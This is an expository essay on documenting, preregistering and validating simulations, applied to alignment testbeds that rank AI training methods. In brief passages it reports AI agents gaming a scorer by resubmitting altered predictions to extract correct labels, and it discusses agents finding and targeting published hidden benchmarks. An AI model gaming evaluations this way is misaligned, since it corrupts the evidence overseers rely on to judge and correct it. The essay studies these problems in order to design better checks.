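ODD's designers first revised it in 2010, after more than 50 publications had used it. By 2020 they had listed more problems, including confusing terms and a lack of guidance beyond a short template in the supplement to a paywalled article. Many descriptions still lacked the detail that a second programmer would need. Grimm and colleagues think this is because modellers tend to describe the model in their heads, which is always simpler than the program. They advise modellers to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

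Full descriptions are also long, often five to ten pages, so they end up in a supplement that reviewers may not read carefully. The 2020 revision therefore came with a template for a short version, *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020), which recommends writing the full description first. The revision also added patterns to the first element and gave modellers room to explain their design choices. The share of agent-based papers that use ODD changed little overall between 2011 and 2019, and has grown significantly only in the life sciences.

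An ODD description covers the finished model. TRACE, a companion format, adds a record of how the modellers built and tested it. Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues proposed TRACE in *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making* (2010), after finding that ecologists had long known what good modelling practice was but widely ignored it. In *Towards better modelling and decision support* (2014), Meli, Grimm and colleagues redefined TRACE as a tool for planning and carrying out the work as well as documenting it. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE* recommends that modellers keep a running notebook, as laboratory scientists do, and later compile the TRACE document from it.

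AlpacaFarm's label noise shows why such a notebook is useful. A description of the finished simulator might give only the rate of reversed labels. A notebook would also record that the designers picked this rate because it produced overoptimization, so readers would know not to count the overoptimization as an independent success.

### How much researchers report

Most agent-based modellers have not published their code. *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (Janssen, 2017) checked 2,367 articles from 1990 to 2014 and found that about 10% made the model code available. The share was similar for publicly funded work. *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models* (Janssen, Pritchard and Lee, 2020) later surveyed 7,500 publications and found that availability had increased.

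Independent checks are rarer still. *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* (Huang and Cetinkaya, 2026) collects surveys from several fields. Zhang and Robinson found 348 articles on agent-based modelling in six journals, and only nine tried to replicate an existing model, even in part. Jalali and colleagues assessed 1,613 articles that used simulation in health policy and epidemiology, and almost half did not report the details of the model. Of the 100 they examined more closely, only about 2% provided code and discussed reproducibility. Riehl and colleagues looked at more than 11,000 transport simulation studies. About 5% came with a repository, and most of the repositories were of little use.

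Researchers have little to gain in citations from sharing their material, since Riehl's group found no significant difference between simulation studies with and without a repository. When the group asked 87 researchers what stopped them from sharing, their reasons included lack of time, legal problems and low confidence in the state of their material.

Simulations built on language models have similar gaps. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 in 2025 and found systematic weaknesses in how researchers had validated them. None of these surveys covers alignment testbeds. The nearest evidence is the count of what model organism studies measured. Most of those studies did not report general knowledge.

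### Recording what a language model was told

In a conventional agent-based model, rules or equations decide what an agent does, and modellers list them under Submodels. An agent built on a language model responds to a prompt that the program assembles as it runs, from fixed instructions, a persona, part of the history and a question. The program then has to turn the reply into an action. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, propose five additions to ODD to cover this:

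- The agent's memory, tools and possible actions.
- Its persona, word for word. Ye and colleagues found that presenting the same persona as prose, a list or a table changed how often agents cooperated by up to 76 percentage points with one model, but by only about one point with another.
- Every model in the system, including any judge, with its exact version, dates of access and sampling settings.
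- Every kind of call to a model.
- Validation, including the number of runs and whether anyone tried other wordings.

The core of the proposal is the entry for each call, which has 15 items. Some describe the prompt, including its fixed text, the order of its parts and how much history it contains. Others cover the reply: how the program extracts an answer, what makes an answer invalid, how many times the program retries, what it does if every attempt fails, and how often that happens.

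To test whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters, here M and Q. Two agents gain 100 points each if they choose the same letter and lose 50 each if they differ, so the group gradually settles on one letter. The researchers built a baseline and seven variants that each changed one design choice, and ran every version 20 times.

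The baseline settled on M in 35% of runs. Six of the seven variants made changes such as listing the oldest memories first or storing memories as JSON instead of a table, and they settled on M in 30% to 55% of runs. The seventh prompted the model as a player in the game, whereas the original paper prompted it as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With this change, all 20 runs settled on M, in about five rounds instead of 16.

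The original paper did state the observer instruction, so this result shows what can happen when a reader overlooks a detail, not when an author omits one. With 20 runs, the 95% interval for the baseline is 18% to 57%, so the other choices may matter too. The rebuild also used a different language model and sampling settings from the original, so it can't show what the original system would have done.

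The model's individual choices did not predict what groups of agents would do. When the researchers gave the model two mirror-image histories and asked for one choice, it leaned toward Q if told it was a player, but every group of agents told the same thing settled on M. Validating a simulated judge one answer at a time may likewise miss what happens when a whole training run depends on its answers.

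Downes and colleagues then read 28 published simulations and checked whether an independent programmer could work out each item from the paper and its linked files or would have to guess. The table gives the number of studies for some details of the main call. The totals differ because some details did not apply to every study or were in files the researchers could not get.

| Detail | Missing | Partly described | Complete |
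|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| How much history the agent sees | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| How the program extracts an answer | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| How the program retries after an invalid reply | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| How often replies were invalid | 25 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 28 studies described its main call completely. Downes's group reports that 77% of the entries for the 12 items on building prompts and handling replies were "undetermined". This sounds worse than it is, because by the group's own counts 43% of the entries were missing and 34% were partly described.

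One person did all the scoring, and the group tried to rebuild only one of the 28 simulations, the letter game. The details that authors most often leave out may matter least. In the letter game, changing what happens after an invalid reply left the result at exactly 35%, because fewer than 1% of replies were invalid. No one has yet tested whether completing the new form helps a second team rebuild a simulation.

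### Descriptions that a machine can check

Even a detailed prose description can be ambiguous. *VISA* (He, 2026) replaces most of the prose with eight linked tables of symbols and formulas. Four cover the agents: what types there are, which variables they have, what they can observe about each other, and which functions change their variables. The other four cover outside data, inputs and outputs, the schedule, and validation tests with a condition for passing each one.

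Nineteen rules connect the tables. For example, every function must appear in the schedule, and every function in the schedule must exist. A function may use only information that belongs to the agent or that the observation table lets the agent see. An alignment team could use such a table to state that a training method sees the weak teacher's labels but not the score for any single example. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents learned correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. With the rule written down, whoever built the scoring system would have known what to block, though the rule alone would not have stopped the agents.

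He supplies instructions that a language model can follow to fill in the tables, check the rules and write the program. He tested the process on three models by other people. Two came from the library of NetLogo, a popular modelling program, and He rebuilt them in Python. In one, wolves and sheep inherit their stride length. When long strides use extra energy, the wolves' average stride shrinks from 1.0 to 0.78, and when they don't, it grows to 1.18. The Python version reproduced this reversal, but it matched only the direction of another expected result, the change in the sheep's stride.

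This is a modest test because the same project produced both the tables and the new programs, and the language model may have seen the originals in training, since NetLogo's library is public. He acknowledges that nobody has yet compared VISA with an ordinary prose description by giving each to an independent team.

The third model, of contacts between people in a care home, passed all 19 rules, but He could not rebuild it because it depends on a commercial program for simulating movement and on unavailable data. This contradicts He's statement that a description satisfying every rule is guaranteed to be reproducible. The tables were still useful because they showed which parts were missing.

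Some modellers would publish the program instead of a description. *The code is the model* argues that source code represents a model best, and that treating it as the specification removes any mismatch between code and specification by definition. Releasing the code does settle many questions, such as what happens in a tie. But if the code is the specification, it can't be wrong, even if the programmer meant to reverse a quarter of the labels and reversed half. The code also doesn't show which decision the testbed is for, or what the team tried before.

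### Fixing the description before seeing the score

Researchers who can choose among many versions of an experiment can find one that gives the answer they want, even without meaning to. Psychologists responded with preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a version for studies of how language models behave.

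To show the need for it, Vaccaro tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number seen earlier. The test used nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 combinations, each a reasonable way to do the experiment. The results ranged from the reverse of anchoring to a stronger effect than people usually show.

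A team comparing training methods has the same freedom. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and a team that favours A tries 20 versions of its testbed, with different judges and prompts. If the versions' errors are independent and the team uses the usual 5% significance threshold, each version has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that A is significantly better. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

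Vaccaro's template requires exact model versions, complete prompts, sampling settings, and rules for refusals and invalid replies. Researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work and whether the results influenced the final design. They may adapt the experiment as they go if they write the rule in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. Exploration is also allowed if they label it.

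Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try different versions of an experiment without disclosing them. A more serious weakness of preregistration is that a researcher can try different versions first and then register the one that worked best. The template asks for the pilot history and a declaration that data collection has not begun, but a researcher can lie about both.

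Chen and colleagues used software to enforce part of this in their August 2026 study of automated researchers. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper, without results, covering its method's motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. The system then froze the text and published it with the score.

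This prevents an agent from inventing a new rationale once it knows how well a method did. But the agents read the leaderboard before proposing each method, so their search still adapted to earlier scores, and the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. A team could guard against this by also fixing its shortlist and expected ranking before testing the methods on something new.

### A record for a simulated-feedback testbed

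*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to document systems that learn from feedback. Developers keep an updated report of what the system optimizes, why they chose that objective and how it has changed. These reports are designed for deployed systems, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, so they don't cover everything a reader needs to judge a ranking of training methods.

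The record below combines fields from the existing protocols with some new ones. The testbed and all its details are invented. "Proposed" means that none of the protocols described here has a specific place for the field.

| Field | Example entry | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose one of six preference-training methods, A to F, for a single large run | ODD |
| Target setting | A 70-billion-parameter chat model, English requests, paid human judges | Proposed |
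| Required accuracy | The chosen method wins at most 2 points less often than the best of the six | Proposed; VISA has conditions for passing tests |
| Model versions | Trained model: open, 7 billion parameters, exact checkpoint. Judge: hosted, dated version, used 3–14 August | ODD+LLM, preregistration |
| Prompts | Eight judge prompts, in full; order of answers random | ODD+LLM, preregistration |
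| Sampling settings | Judge at temperature 0.7, at most 300 tokens | ODD+LLM, preregistration |
| Invalid replies | Two retries, then a coin flip. Still invalid: 0.4% for B, 6% for F | ODD+LLM; separate rates for each method are proposed |
| Labelling noise | 25% of training labels reversed; also tried 0%, 10% and 35% | VISA for the value and its basis, TRACE for the alternatives |
| Tuning effort | 12 settings each for A to E, 40 for F | Proposed |
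| Number of methods tried | 31, of which 25 were dropped after a pilot; all scores attached | Proposed; preregistration covers pilot prompts and models |
| Patterns used to adjust the testbed | Method A's quality peaks and then falls | ODD; marking their use in calibration is proposed |
| Patterns held out | Human ranking of four older methods; the testbed ordered five of six pairs correctly | Proposed, from pattern-oriented modelling |
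| Known failures | Judge overrates long answers; no test in other languages | Proposed; TRACE covers test results |
| Changes | Judge prompt 3 corrected on 9 August; all methods scored again | TRACE, Reward Reports |

Suppose F wins 60% of the comparisons in which the judge gives a valid reply, and B wins 58%. If a coin flip settles each invalid reply, F's overall rate is 0.94 × 60 + 0.06 × 50 = 59.4% and B's is about 58.0%, so F leads by 1.4 points. If invalid replies count as losses instead, F's rate is 56.4% and B's is 57.8%, so B leads by 1.4 points. The retry rule made no difference in the letter game, but it would determine the ranking here because invalid replies are much more common for F than for B.

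The entry on tuning casts further doubt on F's lead. Suppose the settings make no real difference and scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of B's 12 scores would then typically be about 3.3 points above the average, and the best of F's 40 about 4.3. Luck from the extra tuning would account for about 1.1 points of F's 1.4-point lead. Readers could not discover this from the final scores alone. The team can correct it by rerunning each method's best setting with new random seeds, or by trying another 28 settings for B.

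The held-out pattern only weakly supports the testbed, because a random order of four methods would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. The human ranking also comes from older methods, so it may not apply to F.

### What a complete record cannot fix

A team can fill in every field and still have a bad simulator. The main example He gives of the VISA format, a market in which vendors set prices and customers respond, illustrates this. The vendors pay a wholesale price of $100 per unit. The formula for a vendor's sales multiplies the total demand of 10,000 units by e^(−price), and then by a factor close to 1 at such prices. At $100, this gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ units. Practically all sales at a profitable price are therefore random noise, which has a standard deviation of 500 units and is negative half the time. The tables also omit the starting price, although each vendor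 bases its new price partly on its old one.

He used the market only to explain the format, so the error does not affect the three tests. None of the 19 rules would catch it, because they check whether the entries are consistent with each other, not whether the numbers make sense. But anyone can find it in a few minutes because the formula and the wholesale price are both written down. A complete record therefore lets critics show what is wrong with a testbed, even though it doesn't show that the testbed is good.

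Hosted models cause a different problem, because the company that runs a judge can change or withdraw it. No description can fully solve this. Some services don't reveal which build of a model produced a reply, and none of the 28 studies that Downes's group reviewed recorded the build. Vaccaro suggests archiving all inputs and outputs. With saved labels, another team can train the same reward model again or repeat direct preference optimization on the same pairs. But the team can't use those labels to score a new method, because the old judge never saw its answers. It would help to run a second judge with downloadable weights from the start, so that the team could check whether both judges rank the methods alike while both are available. If they do, later researchers can continue with the downloadable one.

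Publishing everything can also spoil the test. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks to improve but showed them no test examples, and kept the hidden benchmark's data under a separate user account. They name the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures in their paper, as readers would expect. But their agents search the web before proposing a method, so an agent in a later study could find the list and target those benchmarks too.

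The researchers describe this precaution unclearly. In the main text, they write that the agents' briefing never mentions the hidden benchmark, but in the appendix they write that the briefing includes a note that it exists. The difference could matter because an agent that expects a hidden test has more reason to look for methods that work broadly.

A team can publish how it wrote and selected its test items, how many there are and a few examples, while withholding the rest. It can also publish a hash of the full file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. It can give the file to an outside evaluator, who can check the items without making them public. Once the team has made its choice and retired the test, it can release the file, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that these were the original items.

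## How much checking a decision requires: existing standards applied to alignment testbeds

A team that rebuilt its testbed, compared it with people and kept a complete record for every half-hour experiment would have little time for other work. Engineering standards address this by scaling the amount of checking to how much a simulation influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

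### How engineers match the checks to the decision

*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for simulations of medical devices. Its main rule is that a model's credibility should be proportional to how much people rely on it and to the consequences of a wrong decision. It gives no formula for credibility and leaves the choice of tests to engineering judgment.

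*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use simulations to support their applications. It builds on V&V 40. FDA staff explained the process in a 2024 webinar, using a metal implant as an example. The company first states a question about the real world, such as whether the implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load; "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. It then states the context of use, which for the FDA means what the model covers and how its results will be combined with other evidence, such as physical fatigue tests.

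Next, the company assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong answer. Influence is low if physical or animal tests will also help answer the question, and high if the simulation is the only evidence. The consequence can range from inconvenience to death, and a better model does not reduce it because it depends only on the question.

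The risk determines how rigorous the evidence should be on each credibility factor. One factor is the number of physical samples in the validation experiment, which could be one, several or enough for statistical analysis. A company with a medium-risk model could justify using several. The company explains in advance why the planned evidence would be sufficient, and afterwards assesses whether the results were sufficient. For an alignment testbed, a similar factor would be the number of training methods the team has tried in both the testbed and the target setting.

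NASA has a more detailed system. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) was first issued in 2008, partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It suggests rating influence and consequence on five levels each and looking up the combination in a coloured grid. Red means the project should follow the whole standard, yellow means managers decide, and green means there is no pressing need to follow it. A simulation that is the only evidence for a decision is red even if an error would have only moderate consequences. If engineers already have ample test data from the real system, the simulation is never red, even when lives are at stake.

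NASA also grades the evidence itself. The last column of this table is a proposal for applying its validation levels to testbeds.

| Level | What NASA asks for | Possible equivalent for a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with the real system across its full range of use | Rankings agree with real use for every kind of user and task |
| 3 | Key outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment | The ranking agrees with human judgments of the model to be released |
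| 2 | Key outputs agree with a sufficiently similar system | The ranking agrees with human judgments of an older or smaller model |
| 1 | The design fits the problem and agrees with available evidence | The simulated judges are a plausible substitute for people |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Nobody has checked |

A team choosing a method for a model it has not yet trained can reach level 2 at most. NASA does not say which level is high enough, so each project sets its own thresholds and reports any shortfall to the decision-maker. Engineers who use a simulation outside the range in which they tested it must attach a warning about how far outside it was and how this may affect the results.

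### What is mandatory, and whether it helps

NASA's standard contains 43 requirements, but they apply to a project only if its own directives or contracts require them, and managers can drop some with approval. The FDA's guidance is not legally enforceable, and it excludes machine-learning models. None of these documents requires an AI company to check a testbed.

These standards may still be useful for alignment testbeds. The committee behind V&V 40 considers its framework general enough for other disciplines, and *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* (2023) adapted it to trials with simulated patients. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard, and the FDA has proposed, in a draft, a risk-based framework for AI models used in drug development. These documents address whether to trust a particular model's output, so a team choosing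 a training method would have to add its own rank check.

The evidence that such standards improve decisions is limited. The FDA's guidance responds to a real problem, since applications often lacked a clear reason for trusting the model. Hariharan, in *Credibility assessment process in regulatory submissions*, describes a case in which the FDA and a device company applied V&V 40 together, and how this affected the regulator's decision. But a single case can't show what the regulator would have decided without the standard. In the webinar, Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, said he expected little change in how much evidence established uses require. He thought the guidance's main benefit would be a shared structure and language. That might well prevent misunderstandings, but comparing how often decisions went wrong with and without the standard would give stronger evidence that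 it improves them.

### Ranking the evidence for simulated people

Researchers who simulate people have also proposed ways to organize validation evidence. Zhou He, Qi Song and colleagues reviewed 17 ways of validating agent-based models and proposed checking a model at three levels: the individual agents, the mechanism that connects them and the overall output. Vandin (2025), in *Replicated Computations Results (RCR) Report*, reran their software. In one example, the software checked whether the cars in a traffic simulation moved at realistic speeds, whether congestion spread as an epidemic model would predict, and whether congestion was related to the amount of traffic as expected. Vandin reproduced the published results in seconds. This shows that the software works, but not that models that pass its checks lead to better decisions.

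In an alignment testbed, the three levels could be single judgments, how overoptimization progresses, and the ranking of methods. Checking each level separately helps locate a fault. If simulated judgments of single answers match human ones but the testbed ranks the methods wrongly, as happened with AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator, the problem probably arises during training.

In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) borrow a hierarchy of evidence from medicine for simulations whose agents run on language models. Evidence that something works in real life ranks highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and agreement with existing theory. They would accept weaker evidence for a simulation that only guides further research than for one that guides decisions with real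 consequences. They also say researchers do not yet agree on when the results of such simulations apply to real people.

### A simulation that audited itself

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, applied several of these criteria to their own work. They simulated a market in which language models play AI companies, investors and a regulator, while fixed rules determine what customers do, to test whether keeping benchmarks private would bring the companies' scores closer to their customers' satisfaction. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten and widened on three. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs.

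For the audit, Dave and colleagues used a checklist for simulations with language-model agents, Sargent's list of validation activities, and the hierarchy from Vezhnevets's group. One item on the checklist is to avoid prompts that reveal what the researchers expect to find. Dave and colleagues required the simulation to get the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions right, but not the sizes of the effects. They placed their evidence on the lower levels of the hierarchy because nobody can observe how the real market would behave if every benchmark were private.

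Dave and colleagues write that the simulation "predicts no real market", and they do not say that any actual benchmark would behave like the three whose gaps widened. They also simulated the surprise release of a strong open model. In one run, four of the five rival companies raised their research spending, but in three reruns some raised it and others cut it, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how companies would respond.

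As a check, the researchers replaced the language models with simple rules, and the direction of change stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, because both versions use the same scoring code, which accounts for at least 93% of the effect in the rule-based runs. The researchers acknowledge the shared code and tested its role separately, but they still tell benchmark designers that privacy is not a uniform remedy for gaming, which sounds like advice about real benchmarks. Their audit made the limits of the evidence easy to find, but because they audited their own work, they also decided how strictly to apply the result.

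### One testbed, two decisions

A hypothetical team has 40 candidate training methods and a testbed with simulated judges, like the one in the earlier example record. The team first uses the testbed to choose eight methods for trials with human judges on a mid-sized model, and later to help choose the method for a chat model with 50 million users. The protocol here is a proposal, and all its thresholds are illustrative.

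A testbed can be accurate enough to make a shortlist but far too inaccurate to pick the winner. Suppose the testbed's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores in the target setting, and both are normally distributed. Of the 40 methods, the one that is best in the target setting would be among the testbed's top eight about 70% of the time, but ranked first only about 20% of the time.

The risks also differ. The testbed is the only evidence against the 32 methods the team leaves off its shortlist, so its influence is as high as possible. But the consequence of a mistake is minor, because the team can return to a rejected method later. This combination is yellow on NASA's grid. Choosing the final method could have significant consequences, so that decision would be red if the testbed were the only evidence. Good human trials on a similar model, together with some on the real one, would reduce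 the testbed's influence to moderate and move the decision to yellow. If a mistake could be catastrophic, the decision would stay red even with those trials.

| Requirement | Making the shortlist | Choosing the final method |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | New random seeds, and a second judge from another developer | An independent rewrite, in which no finalist beats the chosen method by more than 2 points |
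| Patterns | Two, including a method known to have failed with people | Five fixed in advance, with two kept out of tuning and one picked by a sceptic |
| Rank check | Of the older methods that people have already compared, the best is in the testbed's top half | People judge the finalists and two rejected methods on the mid-sized model, and the testbed's choice is within 2 points of the best |
| Records | Prompts, model versions, settings and every method's score | A full record, fixed before the final results, with any dissenting opinions |
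| Trial on the target | None | The winner, the runner-up and the current method on the model to be released, then a release of the best one to 1% of users |
| Result that stops the decision | A rejected method, tested at random, beats all eight survivors by more than 2 points | Another method beats the winner by more than 2 points, or the winner deceives users more often than the current method |

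To find out whether the shortlist left out something good, the team adds five randomly chosen rejects to the human trials. If one of them beats every shortlisted method by more than the margin, the team stops and reconsiders the other rejects. This check requires little extra testing, but it can easily miss good methods. If four of the 32 rejected methods were that good, a random five would include at least one of them 51% of the time, and a random ten would do so 80% of the time. A team might accept the five-method check if it can easily return to its rejects, but should not if it is about to delete them.

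For the final choice, human judgments are cheap compared with training. It takes about 2,400 comparisons to estimate how often people prefer one model to another, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid for AlpacaFarm's human evaluations, that would cost about $720. The margin accounts for random variation in the judgments but not for differences between training runs, so the team should repeat the training if it can.

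The limited release is meant to catch failures that judges seldom see. If each of the 500,000 people in a one percent release has ten conversations, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about five times, although someone still has to notice it. The release is unsuitable for detecting failures that would be catastrophic even once.

A team that has the budget for only one full-scale run cannot carry out the trial on the target. It could compare the finalists on the largest model it can train several times, and attach a NASA-style warning that nobody has tested the ranking at the final size. Keeping the current method, whose behaviour in real use is already known, would be safer than switching because of a small lead in the testbed.

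### Strict checks and convenient simulators

The strongest argument against strict requirements is that they would slow down work whose main advantage is that it takes little time and effort. A presentation to NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, describes applying and documenting V&V 40 as process-intensive. Rebuilding Axelrod's model of culture took about 60 hours, enough time for 120 of the half-hour training runs Chen's agents used. If every exploratory experiment needed a rebuild, researchers would try far fewer ideas and never test some good ones.

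Strict requirements can also give false assurance. NASA's software handbook noted that six requirements in an older version of the standard called only for documentation. A team that had done nothing could comply with them by writing that down. The current version requires engineers to verify and validate their simulations, but it still sets no minimum level. Someone who hears that a simulation "meets NASA's standard" may wrongly assume that it passed an accuracy test.

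Weak requirements, on the other hand, let one convenient simulator determine which methods a whole field pursues. Suppose ten research groups each use a testbed to shortlist methods, and each testbed has a 30% chance of rejecting the best one. If the testbeds err independently, the chance that all ten groups discard the best method is about six in a million. If all the groups use the same testbed and get the same ranking, the chance is 30%. Each group can truthfully say it was only exploring, but they all drop the method, and nobody gathers the evidence that would have shown the mistake.

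The checks should therefore depend on both how many people rely on a testbed and what they use it for. A private testbed that one team uses for a week needs little more than new seeds and a few random rejects. A testbed that many groups share should have an independent rebuild and a comparison with people. The groups can do both once and share the results. A shared testbed also needs an expiry condition, which NASA requires for its simulations because changes to the real system can make a simulation invalid. The condition could be the arrival of a new generation of models, after which someone would repeat the comparison with people.

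### Why a safety factor cannot repair a ranking

A team might add a margin to a simulator's results instead of checking the simulator further. NASA defines a factor of safety as a multiplier engineers apply to a simulation's inputs or outputs to ensure that the real system meets its requirements. It also defines a model uncertainty factor, which adjusts the results for uncertainty and is based more on past experience than on data. An alignment team could similarly multiply every simulated failure rate by ten.

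A safety factor can help with a decision about one model. If the team will release the model only if it fails at most once in 10,000 conversations, it could apply a factor of 10 and require a simulated rate of at most one in 100,000. Choosing the factor is difficult. When OpenAI forecast misbehaviour from replayed conversations, the worst forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, while the largest error after removing software differences was about 2.5. A factor of 2.5 would have been far too small for the worst case, but a factor of 21 would have greatly exaggerated most of the other risks. If the simulator shows no failures, multiplying the observed rate still gives zero. After 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the team should therefore start from the 95% upper limit of about 0.3%.

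Multiplying every failure rate by the same factor doesn't help the team choose between methods, because it leaves their order unchanged. Suppose method A fails 1% of the time in the testbed and method B fails 2%, but in real use A fails 12% of the time and B 4%. Multiplying by ten gives 10% for A and 20% for B, so A still looks better, and its adjusted rate is still below the real 12%. Multiplying A's rate by 20 and B's by three would put them in the right order, but the team would need to know already that the testbed underestimates A's failure rate by a larger factor than B's, in which case it wouldn't need the adjustment to choose between them.

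An estimate of the simulator's error is more useful for deciding when to ignore its ranking. If every simulated failure rate is within a factor of k of the real one, we can be certain which of two methods is better only when their simulated rates differ by a factor of more than k². If k is 2.5, one method has to fail more than 6.25 times as often as the other in the testbed. If the error were as large as OpenAI's worst one, that method would have to fail more than 400 times as often.
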